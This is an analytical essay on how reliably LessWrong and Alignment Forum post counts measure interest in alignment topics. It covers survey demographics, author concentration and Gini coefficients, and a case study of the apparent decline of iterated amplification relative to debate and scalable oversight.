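Kirchner and colleagues recognised that studying only the Alignment Forum and arXiv might leave out some lines of research. They thought a strong bias was unlikely because authors tend to cross-post or announce "a substantial fraction" of blog posts, reports and newsletters on the Alignment Forum, though they gave no figure.

This was a reasonable argument about the blogs of the time, since people who already use a forum have good reason to share their posts there. Of the 1,326 blog posts in their collection, 479 came from MIRI's website and many others from individual researchers and nonprofits with close ties to the forums. Only 10 came from DeepMind's safety blog, and the list of blogs included none run by OpenAI or Anthropic.

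The argument is weaker now that more early research comes out on company blogs. A commenter asked Bashkansky to cross-post OpenAI's articles to the forums so that they would be easier to notice. Bashkansky promised on launch day to do so, but that doesn't show what happened over the following year. Anthropic's researchers cross-post some of their work, and nobody seems to have published what proportion of its research either company cross-posts.

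Research cross-posted to LessWrong may not appear on the Alignment Forum, and Kirchner and colleagues' argument was only about the Alignment Forum. An analyst worried about missing company research should therefore use LessWrong.

The argument also applies only to published work, since ideas that researchers exchange only by instant message are not cross-posted. Announcing a report on the forum doesn't put its contents there, so the argument is stronger for counting posts than for analyzing their text.

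In an afternoon, an analyst could check how much of Anthropic's published work is cross-posted to LessWrong. Anthropic's index lists a title and month for each of its 78 entries, and the analyst could search LessWrong posts by title and by the URLs they link to. Counting each year separately, with full posts and bare links in different columns, would show whether the cross-posting rate is changing. If LessWrong had 30 of the 37 entries from 2025 but only 8 of the 19 from early 2026, the rate would have fallen from 81% to 42%. A decline in forum posts on Anthropic's favourite topics would then be poor evidence that the company had lost interest in them.

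## Whose interest the forums record

A forum chart leaves out researchers who publish elsewhere, and it gives more weight to the few users who write dozens of posts than to the many who never post. How much an analyst can learn about the alignment field from a LessWrong trend therefore depends on who uses the site and who writes most of the posts.

### Who answers the surveys

A volunteer surveys LessWrong's users most winters. LessWrong's *Surveys* tag page dates the results of the 2024 survey to March 2025. Another survey ran until January 2026.

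The 2024 survey had 279 respondents. About half (49%) lived in the United States, and another 24% lived in the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany or France. Their median age was 31, and 92% gave their sex at birth as male. More than half worked or studied in computing: 37% in practical jobs such as programming, 15% in AI and 6% in other academic computer science. Only 3% were in law and 1.5% in philosophy.

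The organiser did not ask respondents whether they worked on AI safety, so their other answers allow only a rough guess at how many did. The 15% who gave their field as AI must include people who build ordinary AI products, and some safety researchers may have put mathematics or philosophy instead. Asked whether they were part of the AI alignment community, 24% said yes, 29% said "sorta" and 47% said no. Many people could feel part of that community without working in it, so the share who do safety work is probably well under a quarter. Most of the people whose votes and comments are counted in a chart of alignment topics may follow the subject without working on it.

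People choose whether to take the survey, and the number who take it depends heavily on publicity. The organiser promoted the 2024 survey less than the previous one, and the number of respondents halved.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 558 | 279 |
| Had taken an earlier survey | 166 | 140 |
| Had not | 349 | 119 |
| Work or study in AI | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Have published a post on LessWrong | 35% | 41% |

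Nearly all the missing respondents were people who had never taken the survey before. The regulars came back, so the 2024 sample contains a larger proportion of committed users. The share who had published posts may have risen for that reason, and not because LessWrong's readers had become keener on writing. The organiser didn't believe that 27% of LessWrong users had written a post good enough for the front page, as the 2024 answers would imply, and attributed the figure to the kind of person who fills in surveys.

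About 15% of respondents worked in AI in both years, even though roughly half of recent posts or more are about AI. Either people who work in AI write far more than others, or many people with other jobs write about AI. If the second explanation is right, the number of posts is a poor guide to how many people work in the field.

The mix of users may also affect which alignment topics are popular. In data from the MATS training programme, interpretability was the most male-dominated research interest and governance the most female-dominated. MATS linked this to the fields people came from, since software engineering and physics are about 80% male. A site whose respondents are mostly men with computing backgrounds would probably have more posts on interpretability, relative to governance, than a site with more lawyers and political scientists.

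### People who leave

A forum's content also affects who uses it. One commenter on *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* had no technical background and found the discussion of AI frightening. The commenter had hidden the AI tag but still saw so much AI material that they were close to blocking the whole site. Another had used LessWrong since the beginning and now came almost entirely for the AI posts.

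If the first kind of user leaves and the second stays, AI's share of posts rises without anyone becoming more interested in AI. Surveys are bad at detecting this because people who have left don't answer them. In the 2023 survey, respondents rated from 1 to 10 whether LessWrong's heavy turn to AI alignment had been good for the world. The average was 6.7, and a fifth of respondents gave it 4 or less. The organiser also read all the answers about the best and worst things on the site, and recalled "AI content" coming up often in both.

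### Arguments about the culture

Critics of LessWrong think its users share more than an interest in AI. In *Rationalists*, an outsider's introduction to the movement that grew up around the site, Kleske (2026) describes a subculture that mixes probability theory with prophecies of disaster, and repeatedly compares it to a church. Kleske also traces the ideas behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to this subculture, and thinks it has failed to hold itself to account.

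If this is right, a topic could attract many posts because it follows from beliefs that forum members share, even if few outside researchers would give it priority. But the forum would also be worth watching regardless of its size, because ideas popular there could reach companies that build AI.

About 70% of the 2024 respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, so Kleske's description of the movement's adherents as mostly self-taught does not fit them well if it means that they lack formal education. It may better describe people who joined early, and someone with a physics degree can still be self-taught in philosophy.

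Users who defend the site point to the quality of its arguments. When the 2023 survey asked for the best thing about LessWrong, common answers included good discussion norms and intelligent company. The veteran who came for the AI posts valued the thoughtful writers there for their very different outlook, and often disagreed with them. Readers also reward some dissent. Paul Christiano's list of disagreements with Yudkowsky has nearly the same karma as the Yudkowsky post it answers. But survey respondents also named the "echo chamber" and arrogant people among the worst things about the site, so the criticism comes from users as well as outsiders.

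Christiano's reply shows that members can disagree sharply and be applauded for it. It is weaker evidence of openness to outsiders, because Christiano was already one of the best-known researchers on the forum and both writers thought the risk from AI was serious. A fairer test would compare how readers treat equally careful posts by unknown authors who accept the usual assumptions and by those who reject them.

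The same veteran gave an example of how a shared belief could favour a topic. In this account, Yudkowsky's early essays assumed that the brain works inefficiently and is hard to understand. Someone who believes that has little reason to study neuroscience for clues about AI, and more reason to start from formal mathematics. The veteran thought the success of deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, was evidence against this assumption. If this history is correct, the large number of early posts on mathematical theories of agents partly reflects one influential writer's view of the brain.

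### How a few authors can make a topic look large

Alignment foundations, the formal and conceptual groundwork, was the largest of the five clusters that Kirchner and colleagues found in 2022. Its five most frequent authors wrote 154, 95, 94, 57 and 44 of its 988 articles, a total of 444, or 45%. The true share may be lower, because articles that two of the five wrote together are counted twice.

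| Cluster | Articles | Most frequent author | Top five authors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 154 (16%) | 45% |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 55 (10%) | 29% |
| Value alignment | 670 | 54 (8%) | 25% |
| AI governance | 383 | 21 (5%) | 18% |
| Tool alignment | 593 | 20 (3%) | 13% |

Double counting probably matters more for agent alignment, which consists mostly of papers with several authors, than for foundations, where most articles are forum posts by one person. The gap between foundations and the other clusters may therefore be wider than it appears.

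Stuart Armstrong wrote at least 239 articles, over 7% of the collection. They include the 154 on foundations and at least 85 in other clusters. Most researchers in the collection had fewer than five articles.

Suppose a topic gets 100 posts a year, spread among its authors in the same proportions as in alignment foundations. If its most active author moves to another subject, the count falls to about 84. If its five most active authors all leave, it could fall to 55. A chart would show the topic losing nearly half its posts, even though everyone else was writing as much as before. The real drop might be larger, because other people would have fewer posts to answer.

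Authors may also stop posting at the same time for the same reason. The second and third authors on the list, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both worked at MIRI, a small nonprofit. Together they wrote up to 189 of the 988 articles, so a change of plan there could have removed almost a fifth of the new posts.

### The Gini coefficient

Kirchner and colleagues measured how unequal the authors in each cluster were with the **Gini coefficient**, which economists use mainly for incomes. It is 0 if every author has written the same number of articles, and it approaches 1 if one author out of many has written them all:

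**Gini coefficient = average difference between two authors' post counts ÷ (2 × average posts per author)**

The average difference comes from comparing every author with every author, including themselves. Suppose five people write 1, 1, 1, 2 and 15 posts. The 25 comparisons give an average difference of 4.64, and the average number of posts is 4, so the coefficient is 4.64 ÷ (2 × 4), or 0.58. Now suppose the author with 15 posts leaves.

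| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 20 | 5 | −75% |
| Authors | 5 | 4 | −20% |
| Posts by the typical (median) author | 1 | 1 | None |
| Gini coefficient | 0.58 | 0.15 | |

The number of posts falls by three quarters, but only one person in five has lost interest. A sharp fall in the coefficient alongside a fall in posts suggests that a very active author has left. If half the authors had left at random, the number of posts would also have fallen, but there would be no particular reason to expect the coefficient to change.

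A topic can have a low coefficient and still depend on very few authors. If a topic's only two authors write 50 posts each, the coefficient is 0, yet the count would halve if either one left. The coefficient also depends on whom the analyst includes. Adding five members who wrote nothing to the original five authors raises it from 0.58 to 0.79, although the posts are the same. It is best to give the number of authors and the top author's share alongside the coefficient, and to redraw the chart without that author.

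Activity on the EA Forum is similarly unequal. *EA EDA*, the study of the forum's activity in 2023, found that a few accounts were extremely active and most posted or commented only a handful of times. The differences were so large that its charts use a logarithmic scale.

One of those accounts, EA Japan, may have created a trend. It published more posts than any other account that year and was much more active in the second half than in the first. "Effective altruism in Japanese" was among the tags that rose furthest in the rankings between the two halves. The tag had the lowest average karma of any with at least 20 posts, presumably because few of the forum's readers know Japanese. Its rise is much better evidence of one group's effort than of growing interest across the forum.

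### Informal writing and missing citations

A typical LessWrong post is an informal, often long argument by a single author. Writers can publish an idea without running an experiment or surveying earlier work, so some topics take much less effort to write about than others.

*EA EDA* warns of "bikeshedding", the habit of spending the most time on whatever is easiest to have an opinion about. The name comes from a story about a committee that quickly approves a nuclear power station and then argues at length about a bicycle shed. The study's example is that few people can judge the effect size in a trial of a nutrition programme, but almost anyone can produce a bold opinion about AI from first principles. The same must be true within alignment. A person can write in an evening about whether AI will seek power, but an interpretability experiment may take weeks and require programming skills.

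The site's shared vocabulary makes writing even quicker for those who know it. LessWrong's traditional background reading is a collection of about 400 of Yudkowsky's essays, and 41% of the 2024 respondents had read all or nearly all of them, so writers can refer to an idea by its nickname. One commenter in the 2022 discussion wrote that reading the site had felt risky "since DWD", without explaining that this meant Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post.

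Newcomers have to learn the forum's terms or risk repeating an argument that regulars have considered settled for years. A machine-learning researcher with a relevant result may well decide that writing a conference paper is easier. Topics that developed on the forum therefore have an advantage there over topics with their own established literature.

The reader who complained in the 2022 discussion that posts seldom cite earlier work had trouble judging posts that seemed familiar. From skimming one, the reader couldn't tell whether the author was adding something new to earlier work, trying to explain it better, or unknowingly reinventing it. Finding out meant reading the whole post, so the reader usually gave up.

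A new idea that resembles an old one may get few votes and comments because experienced readers assume they have seen it before. Newcomers may upvote a repeated idea because it is new to them. A topic could therefore gain posts and karma for years even if few of the posts contain new ideas.

The reader proposed that people writing AI posts should say what they are building on and what is new, and expected this to result in fewer but better posts. For example, a topic might get 40 posts in a year, 10 of which repeat older posts that their writers didn't know about. If the rule led those writers to do a quick search and drop their posts, the count would fall by 25%, to 30, even though the topic had lost nothing of value.

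Others in the discussion liked the idea but saw practical obstacles. One had many references to share but found formatting them for LessWrong tedious, and wanted software that would search for related papers as people typed. Another suggested using a language model to find related posts. A third had thought about a standard layout for alignment articles, like the methods and results sections of a scientific paper. That would work only if writers thought it improved their posts enough to justify the effort.

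An analyst can find posts that repeat older ones in similar words by comparing the text of each new post with earlier posts and reading the closest matches. But informal writers often explain the same argument with completely different stories, so a low similarity score doesn't show that an idea is new.

### Comparing a forum with a survey of its community

One EA Forum user estimated that roughly half of the forum's top posts were about AI, and compared this with the roughly one third of people in the movement who were concerned about AI risk. Another user corrected the second figure, replying that 31% of respondents to the 2024 survey of effective altruists had picked AI risk as their *top* cause, while 86 to 96% were concerned about it.

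The correction reverses the comparison, since AI looks overrepresented on the forum next to the 31% but underrepresented next to the 86 to 96%. Both comparisons are valid, but someone who ranks AI risk first and someone who is merely concerned about it are not equally likely to post about it.

AI can also be the subject of half of top posts and the top cause of only 31% of people, because a post count gives the most weight to those who write the most. Suppose everyone writes only about their top cause. AI would make up half of all posts if the 31% who put it first each wrote 2.2 times as many posts as the other 69%. That is not a large difference given how unequal activity on the forum is.

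AI would also make up half of all posts if everyone wrote equally often, the 31% wrote only about AI, and the other 69% devoted a little over a quarter of their posts to it. Someone whose main concern is global health might easily write about AI now and then, for instance about how it could affect poor countries.

The estimate also concerned top posts, which readers select. In 2023 AI safety was the most common topic on the EA Forum by number of posts, but it came third in total karma, behind Community and Building effective altruism. A list of top posts from that year could therefore have contained a smaller share of AI posts than the forum as a whole. The user who made the estimate didn't define "top posts" or say what period it covered, so the figure of one half is too vague to compare with another year's.

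*EA EDA* gives a simpler reason for the forum and survey to differ, which is that the EA Forum doesn't cover the whole movement. Its author knew of influential people in effective altruism who rarely posted, though they might read the forum. A survey can reach such people, but they choose whether to respond. One reader of the 2024 results noticed what looked like a 40% drop in respondents since 2022. If people who cared most about AI were more or less likely than others to stop responding, the 31% would be biased too.

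A better comparison would use the same people for both figures. The organiser of the LessWrong survey publishes individual answers from respondents who permit it, including whether they have ever posted and whether they consider themselves part of the AI alignment community. An analyst could compare the share who identify with that community among people who have posted and people who only read. If it were 40% among posters and 15% among readers, post counts would exaggerate readers' interest in alignment, even among those keen enough to fill in a survey.

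## Testing a claim that a topic has declined

A fall in a tag's post count shows that alignment researchers have lost interest in the topic only if five premises are true. Any of them can be false even if the count is accurate.

| Premise | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The tag picks out the topic equally well throughout | Hand-checked samples from early and late years show a change in recall or precision large enough to produce the fall |
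| The flow of posts fell | Counts by publication date, over complete periods, are level or rising, or the drop is small enough to be chance |
| Site-wide changes don't explain the fall | Posts on other AI topics fell by a similar proportion, or a new rule hit this topic at the same time |
| The work did not move to another venue or name | Work on the same idea, on another site or under another label, grew by about as much as the tag's posts fell |
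| Forum users' attention tracks that of the wider field | Researchers who don't use the forums publish as much on the topic as before |

An analyst who is 80% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be about 33% sure that all of them hold. If any of them is false, the topic may still have declined, but the chart is no longer good evidence of it.

Iterated amplification, an approach to training AI, is a useful test case. Its tag gets few new posts, and several related ideas have their own tags. One user posted the question *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*

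### How iterated amplification works

Suppose a person must judge whether a 300-page safety report is sound. The person splits the question into pieces, such as whether the statistics in chapter 4 are right, gives each piece to a copy of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. This is called the amplification step because the person and the assistants together can handle harder questions than the person alone.

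Developers then train a new model to give the team's answers directly, a step called distillation. The new model becomes the assistant in the next round, where the team takes on harder questions. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* tag page credits the approach mainly to Paul Christiano and describes it as using each aligned AI to build a slightly smarter one that is still aligned. The approach works only if people can break hard problems into pieces and each new model is as trustworthy as the team it learned from.

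### Posts and authors by year

In February 2026 the tag page listed 62 posts with their dates. The last column of the table uses the yearly totals from LessWrong's Annual Review, which are missing for some years.

| Year | Posts | By Christiano | Distinct authors | Per 1,000 LessWrong posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 8 | 11 | 12.3 |
| 2019 | 14 | 9 | 7 | – |
| 2020 | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| 2021 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.3 |
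| 2022 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1.3 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2025 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |

The number of posts fell by two thirds between 2018 and 2022, but much of this fall was due to the end of one author's series. Christiano published 16 of the posts in 14 weeks, from November 2018 to early February 2019. Posts by other people fell from 13 in 2018 to 5 in 2019 and then stayed between 6 and 8 a year until 2022. Even the 13 from 2018 depended on him to some extent, since five of them have "Paul" or "Christiano" in the title.

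The later drop, unlike the earlier one, involved most of the tag's authors. From 2020 to 2022 the tag gained 22 posts, and from 2023 to 2025 it gained 5, each by a different author. If each post were equally likely to fall in either period, the chance of 5 or fewer falling in the later one would be less than 1 in 1,000. A chart of post counts alone would date the decline to 2019, when a prolific author finished a series, but the author counts date it to 2023, when nearly everyone else stopped posting too.

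However, the dated list is incomplete. LessWrong's August 2026 index lists 72 posts under the tag, ten more than the dated list. If all ten were from 2023 to 2025, the split would be 22 to 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of the ten could be new posts from 2026, but it is unlikely that all of them are. New posts can't fully explain such gaps, because the Scalable Oversight tag has 59 posts in the August index and only 51 on a list from October, two months later. The index may count posts that the site no longer displays. For example, a post with −5 karma from December 2024 was on LessWrong's list for Iterated Amplification in April 2025 but was gone by the following February. An analyst should download the posts directly and find the missing ten before publishing a chart.

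### Could tagging explain the fall?

The tag misses some posts, including the question about whether people have given up on the idea, even though that question's title contains the proposal's full name.

The activity log on the Alignment Forum's *Iterated Amplification* page suggests why. Of the 19 most recent uses of the tag up to early 2025, 14 were by authors tagging their own posts and four were by LessWrong staff. An author who works on a similar idea under another name probably won't add the tag, and few others will add it for them. Taggers also seem to have stopped adding older posts, since LessWrong's lists from April 2024 and February 2026 contain the same 60 posts from 2018 to 2023.

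Recall may therefore have fallen, but it would have had to drop by 77%, for instance from 80% to 18%, for the true number of posts to have stayed level after 2022. In that case, at least 17 posts from 2023 to 2025 would be missing from the list. A text search for "iterated amplification" and "IDA" (iterated distillation and amplification) should find many of them if they exist.

The share of counted posts that are actually about IDA has probably fallen too, which would make the real decline steeper. Only two of the five latest posts mention IDA or breaking up tasks in their titles. Another is about whether a machine-learning agent could abandon its goals in unfamiliar situations.

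### Site-wide changes

Posts tagged Iterated Amplification fell from 13 in 2021–2022 to 4 in 2023–2024, even though the total number of posts on LessWrong rose 13%, from 9,836 to 11,090. Posts tagged AI-Assisted Alignment rose from about 22 to 57 between the same two periods.

Stricter moderation is a more plausible explanation, but it accounts for little of the decline. It began in the spring of 2023 and most affected newcomers writing about AI. Three of the 13 earlier posts have fewer than 10 points, and moderators might have rejected them under the later rules. But two of the four later posts also have fewer than 10 points, and excluding low-scoring posts from both periods still leaves a drop from 10 posts to 2.

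### Looking for the work under other names

Renaming a topic can make interest in it appear to decline. If researchers wrote 20 posts a year under an old name and then switched to a new one, the old tag would drop to zero posts a year and the new tag would look like a new field. Scalable oversight may be an example. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* page defines it as the problem of reliably supervising AI outputs even as AI systems become smarter than humans, and lists iterated distillation and amplification as one variant, alongside debate and imitative generalization.

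Raymond Arnold created the Alignment Forum's *Scalable Oversight* tag around April 2024, according to the log on its page. Only two of the tag's 51 dated posts are from before December 2023, so a chart of the tag would make the problem of scalable oversight look new. Taggers did not add the older work, and only one of the 62 posts on iterated amplification also has the *Scalable Oversight* tag.

If a topic was renamed, the newer posts should contain the old idea and some of the same people should be writing them. Similar timing alone doesn't prove a rename. None of the Scalable Oversight posts since 2023 mentions iterated amplification or IDA in its title, while six mention debate. Of all the Scalable Oversight posts since 2023, 33 list a single author, and none of these authors had written under the Iterated Amplification tag. The list doesn't show who wrote the joint posts, so some overlap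 is possible. This looks like different people working on related methods.

The newer tag's meaning has also changed. In December 2025 LessWrong described scalable oversight as an approach to AI control in which AI systems supervise one another. By April 2026 an editor had replaced this with the broader definition. The tag gained 24 posts in the first nine months or so of 2026, compared with 15 in all of 2025, and some of the increase could come from the new definition.

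**Debate** is a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. It can't be a new name for iterated amplification, because people were already posting about both in 2018. But in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, called debate "pretty closely related" to Christiano's iterated amplification. One comment on LessWrong's Debate tag page calls debate a technique for iterated amplification and complains that both tags have bad descriptions. None of the 35 posts on iterated amplification from 2018 and 2019 has the Debate tag, but 11 of the 22 from 2020 to 2022 do, because authors had begun to treat the two as parts of one subject.

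The Debate tag grew from 12 posts in 2024 to 36 in 2025, probably because of posts on other topics rather than writers moving over from iterated amplification. In each year from 2022 to 2025, six titles under the tag contain some form of the word "debate", so the number of posts about debate probably stayed about the same. Of the 36 posts from 2025 on LessWrong's *Debate (AI safety technique)* page, 22 have 1 point or less, including one about a non-dual language and another about an AI health risk score.

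**Factored cognition**, the idea of splitting reasoning into small, mostly independent tasks, is the basis of the amplification step. The topic declined at about the same time. LessWrong's *Factored Cognition* page lists 12 posts from 2020, seven of them by one author, and only one from 2024 and 2025 combined. The user who asked whether people had given up on iterated amplification thought the two declines were connected. The research organisation Ought had tried and failed to make factored cognition work, which had made many people pessimistic. The user doubted that this failure ruled out iterated amplification, because Ought wanted sub-problems that someone could finish quickly, which iterated amplification doesn't require.

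AI-assisted alignment is growing, but it addresses a different question from iterated amplification. LessWrong's *AI-Assisted Alignment* page covers plans in which AI helps substantially with alignment research. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, for example, AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. This doesn't require splitting a hard question into pieces and training a model on the combined answer, as iterated amplification does. None of the 62 posts on iterated amplification carries the *AI-Assisted Alignment* tag.

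Its growth is also hard to measure. About half of its 75 posts from 2025 have 1 point or less, and it omits relevant work such as the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its paper on the difficulty of automating alignment (UK AISI, 2026).

A topic may have more than one name. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses "amplified oversight", which a search for "scalable oversight" would miss. LessWrong's *AI Oversight* tag has a similar name but mostly concerns checking a model's internals for misalignment, so merging its 26 posts with those tagged *Scalable Oversight* would combine two subjects.

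The four tags other than AI-assisted alignment can be treated as one family. The last column counts each post only once and excludes posts with 1 point or less.

| Year | Iterated Amplification | Debate | Factored Cognition | Scalable Oversight | Distinct posts with at least 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| 2019 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 22 |
| 2020 | 9 | 17 | 12 | 2 | 28 |
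| 2021 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2022 | 7 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 22 |
| 2023 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 2024 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 16 |
| 2025 | 1 | 36 | 1 | 15 | 23 |

Iterated amplification accounted for 21 of the family's 25 posts in 2018 and 1 of 23 in 2025. The family's total has no clear trend. Eight of the 2025 posts are plainly about something else, including three about sparse autoencoders, and removing all eight leaves 15. The same test would also remove some posts from earlier years.

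The family's share of LessWrong posts fell from about 15 per 1,000 in 2018 to about 3 per 1,000 in 2024.

### Evidence from papers

Recent papers treat iterated amplification mostly as background. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) each give it one sentence, citing a 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The first mentions it together with recursive reward modeling, a related proposal to break the evaluation of hard tasks into simpler parts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers debate, recursive reward modeling and models that grade intermediate steps in its section on scalable oversight, but doesn't mention iterated amplification.

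Debate is much more active. At least four papers on it came out between May and November 2026:

- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports experiments in which debate helps a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model.
- *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and proposes moving on to "fuzzy" tasks that no program can grade.
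- *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls debate one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight and designs a new set of rules with mathematical guarantees.
- *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of scalable oversight should focus on learning, since even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of very hard computational problems.

In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described a research agenda centred on debate between AI systems as a "fork" of older alignment ideas. He credited the original debate paper, which Christiano co-wrote, and related work by Barnes, Evan Hubinger and others. Today's debate research therefore descends from the same group of ideas, but it is not iterated amplification under a new name.

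These papers are too few to establish a trend. To establish one, an analyst would have to count the papers that develop or test iterated amplification each year, leaving out those that only cite it, because citations can keep rising for years after people stop working on an idea.

### What declined

The evidence best supports the claim that one specific proposal, iterated amplification, declined on the forums. People largely stopped writing new posts about it after 2022, and neither the growth of LessWrong nor moderation explains this. The few recent papers fit the same pattern. The main weaknesses in the evidence are that ten posts are undated and recall was not measured.

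If the name had declined but the method hadn't, the same method should appear under another label. The titles under Scalable Oversight give little sign of that. But people can also stop naming an idea because it has become ordinary practice. Developers sometimes have a model reason at length and then train it to give the conclusion directly, which are much the same two steps as amplification and distillation. Someone who counts this as iterated amplification could reasonably say that the name faded because part of the idea became routine. Tags can't show whether that is right, because people who write about routine training methods have no reason to mention a proposal from 2018.

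The claim that a whole line of work declined is false. The four related tags together gained about as many posts in 2023 and 2024 as in the two years before, and researchers are still publishing new theory and experiments on debate. A reader couldn't tell from a chart of iterated amplification alone whether only that topic had declined or the whole line of work had.

### What a trustworthy chart should report

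A chart that claims to show a topic's decline needs at least six figures for an early period and a late one, along with the date of the download. For iterated amplification, four of them are available:

| Figure | 2021–22 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on the topic, by publication date | 13 | 4 |
| All posts on the site | 9,836 | 11,090 |
| Distinct authors (most posts by one author) | 13 (2) | 4 (1) |
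| Distinct posts under the topic's tag and its closest relatives | 32 | 31 |
| Recall and precision in a hand-checked sample | Not measured | Not measured |
| Papers that develop the idea | Not counted | Not counted |

The last two rows take the most work because they require reading posts and papers. For a topic this small, reading every LessWrong post from those four years that mentions iterated amplification or IDA would probably take a few days.
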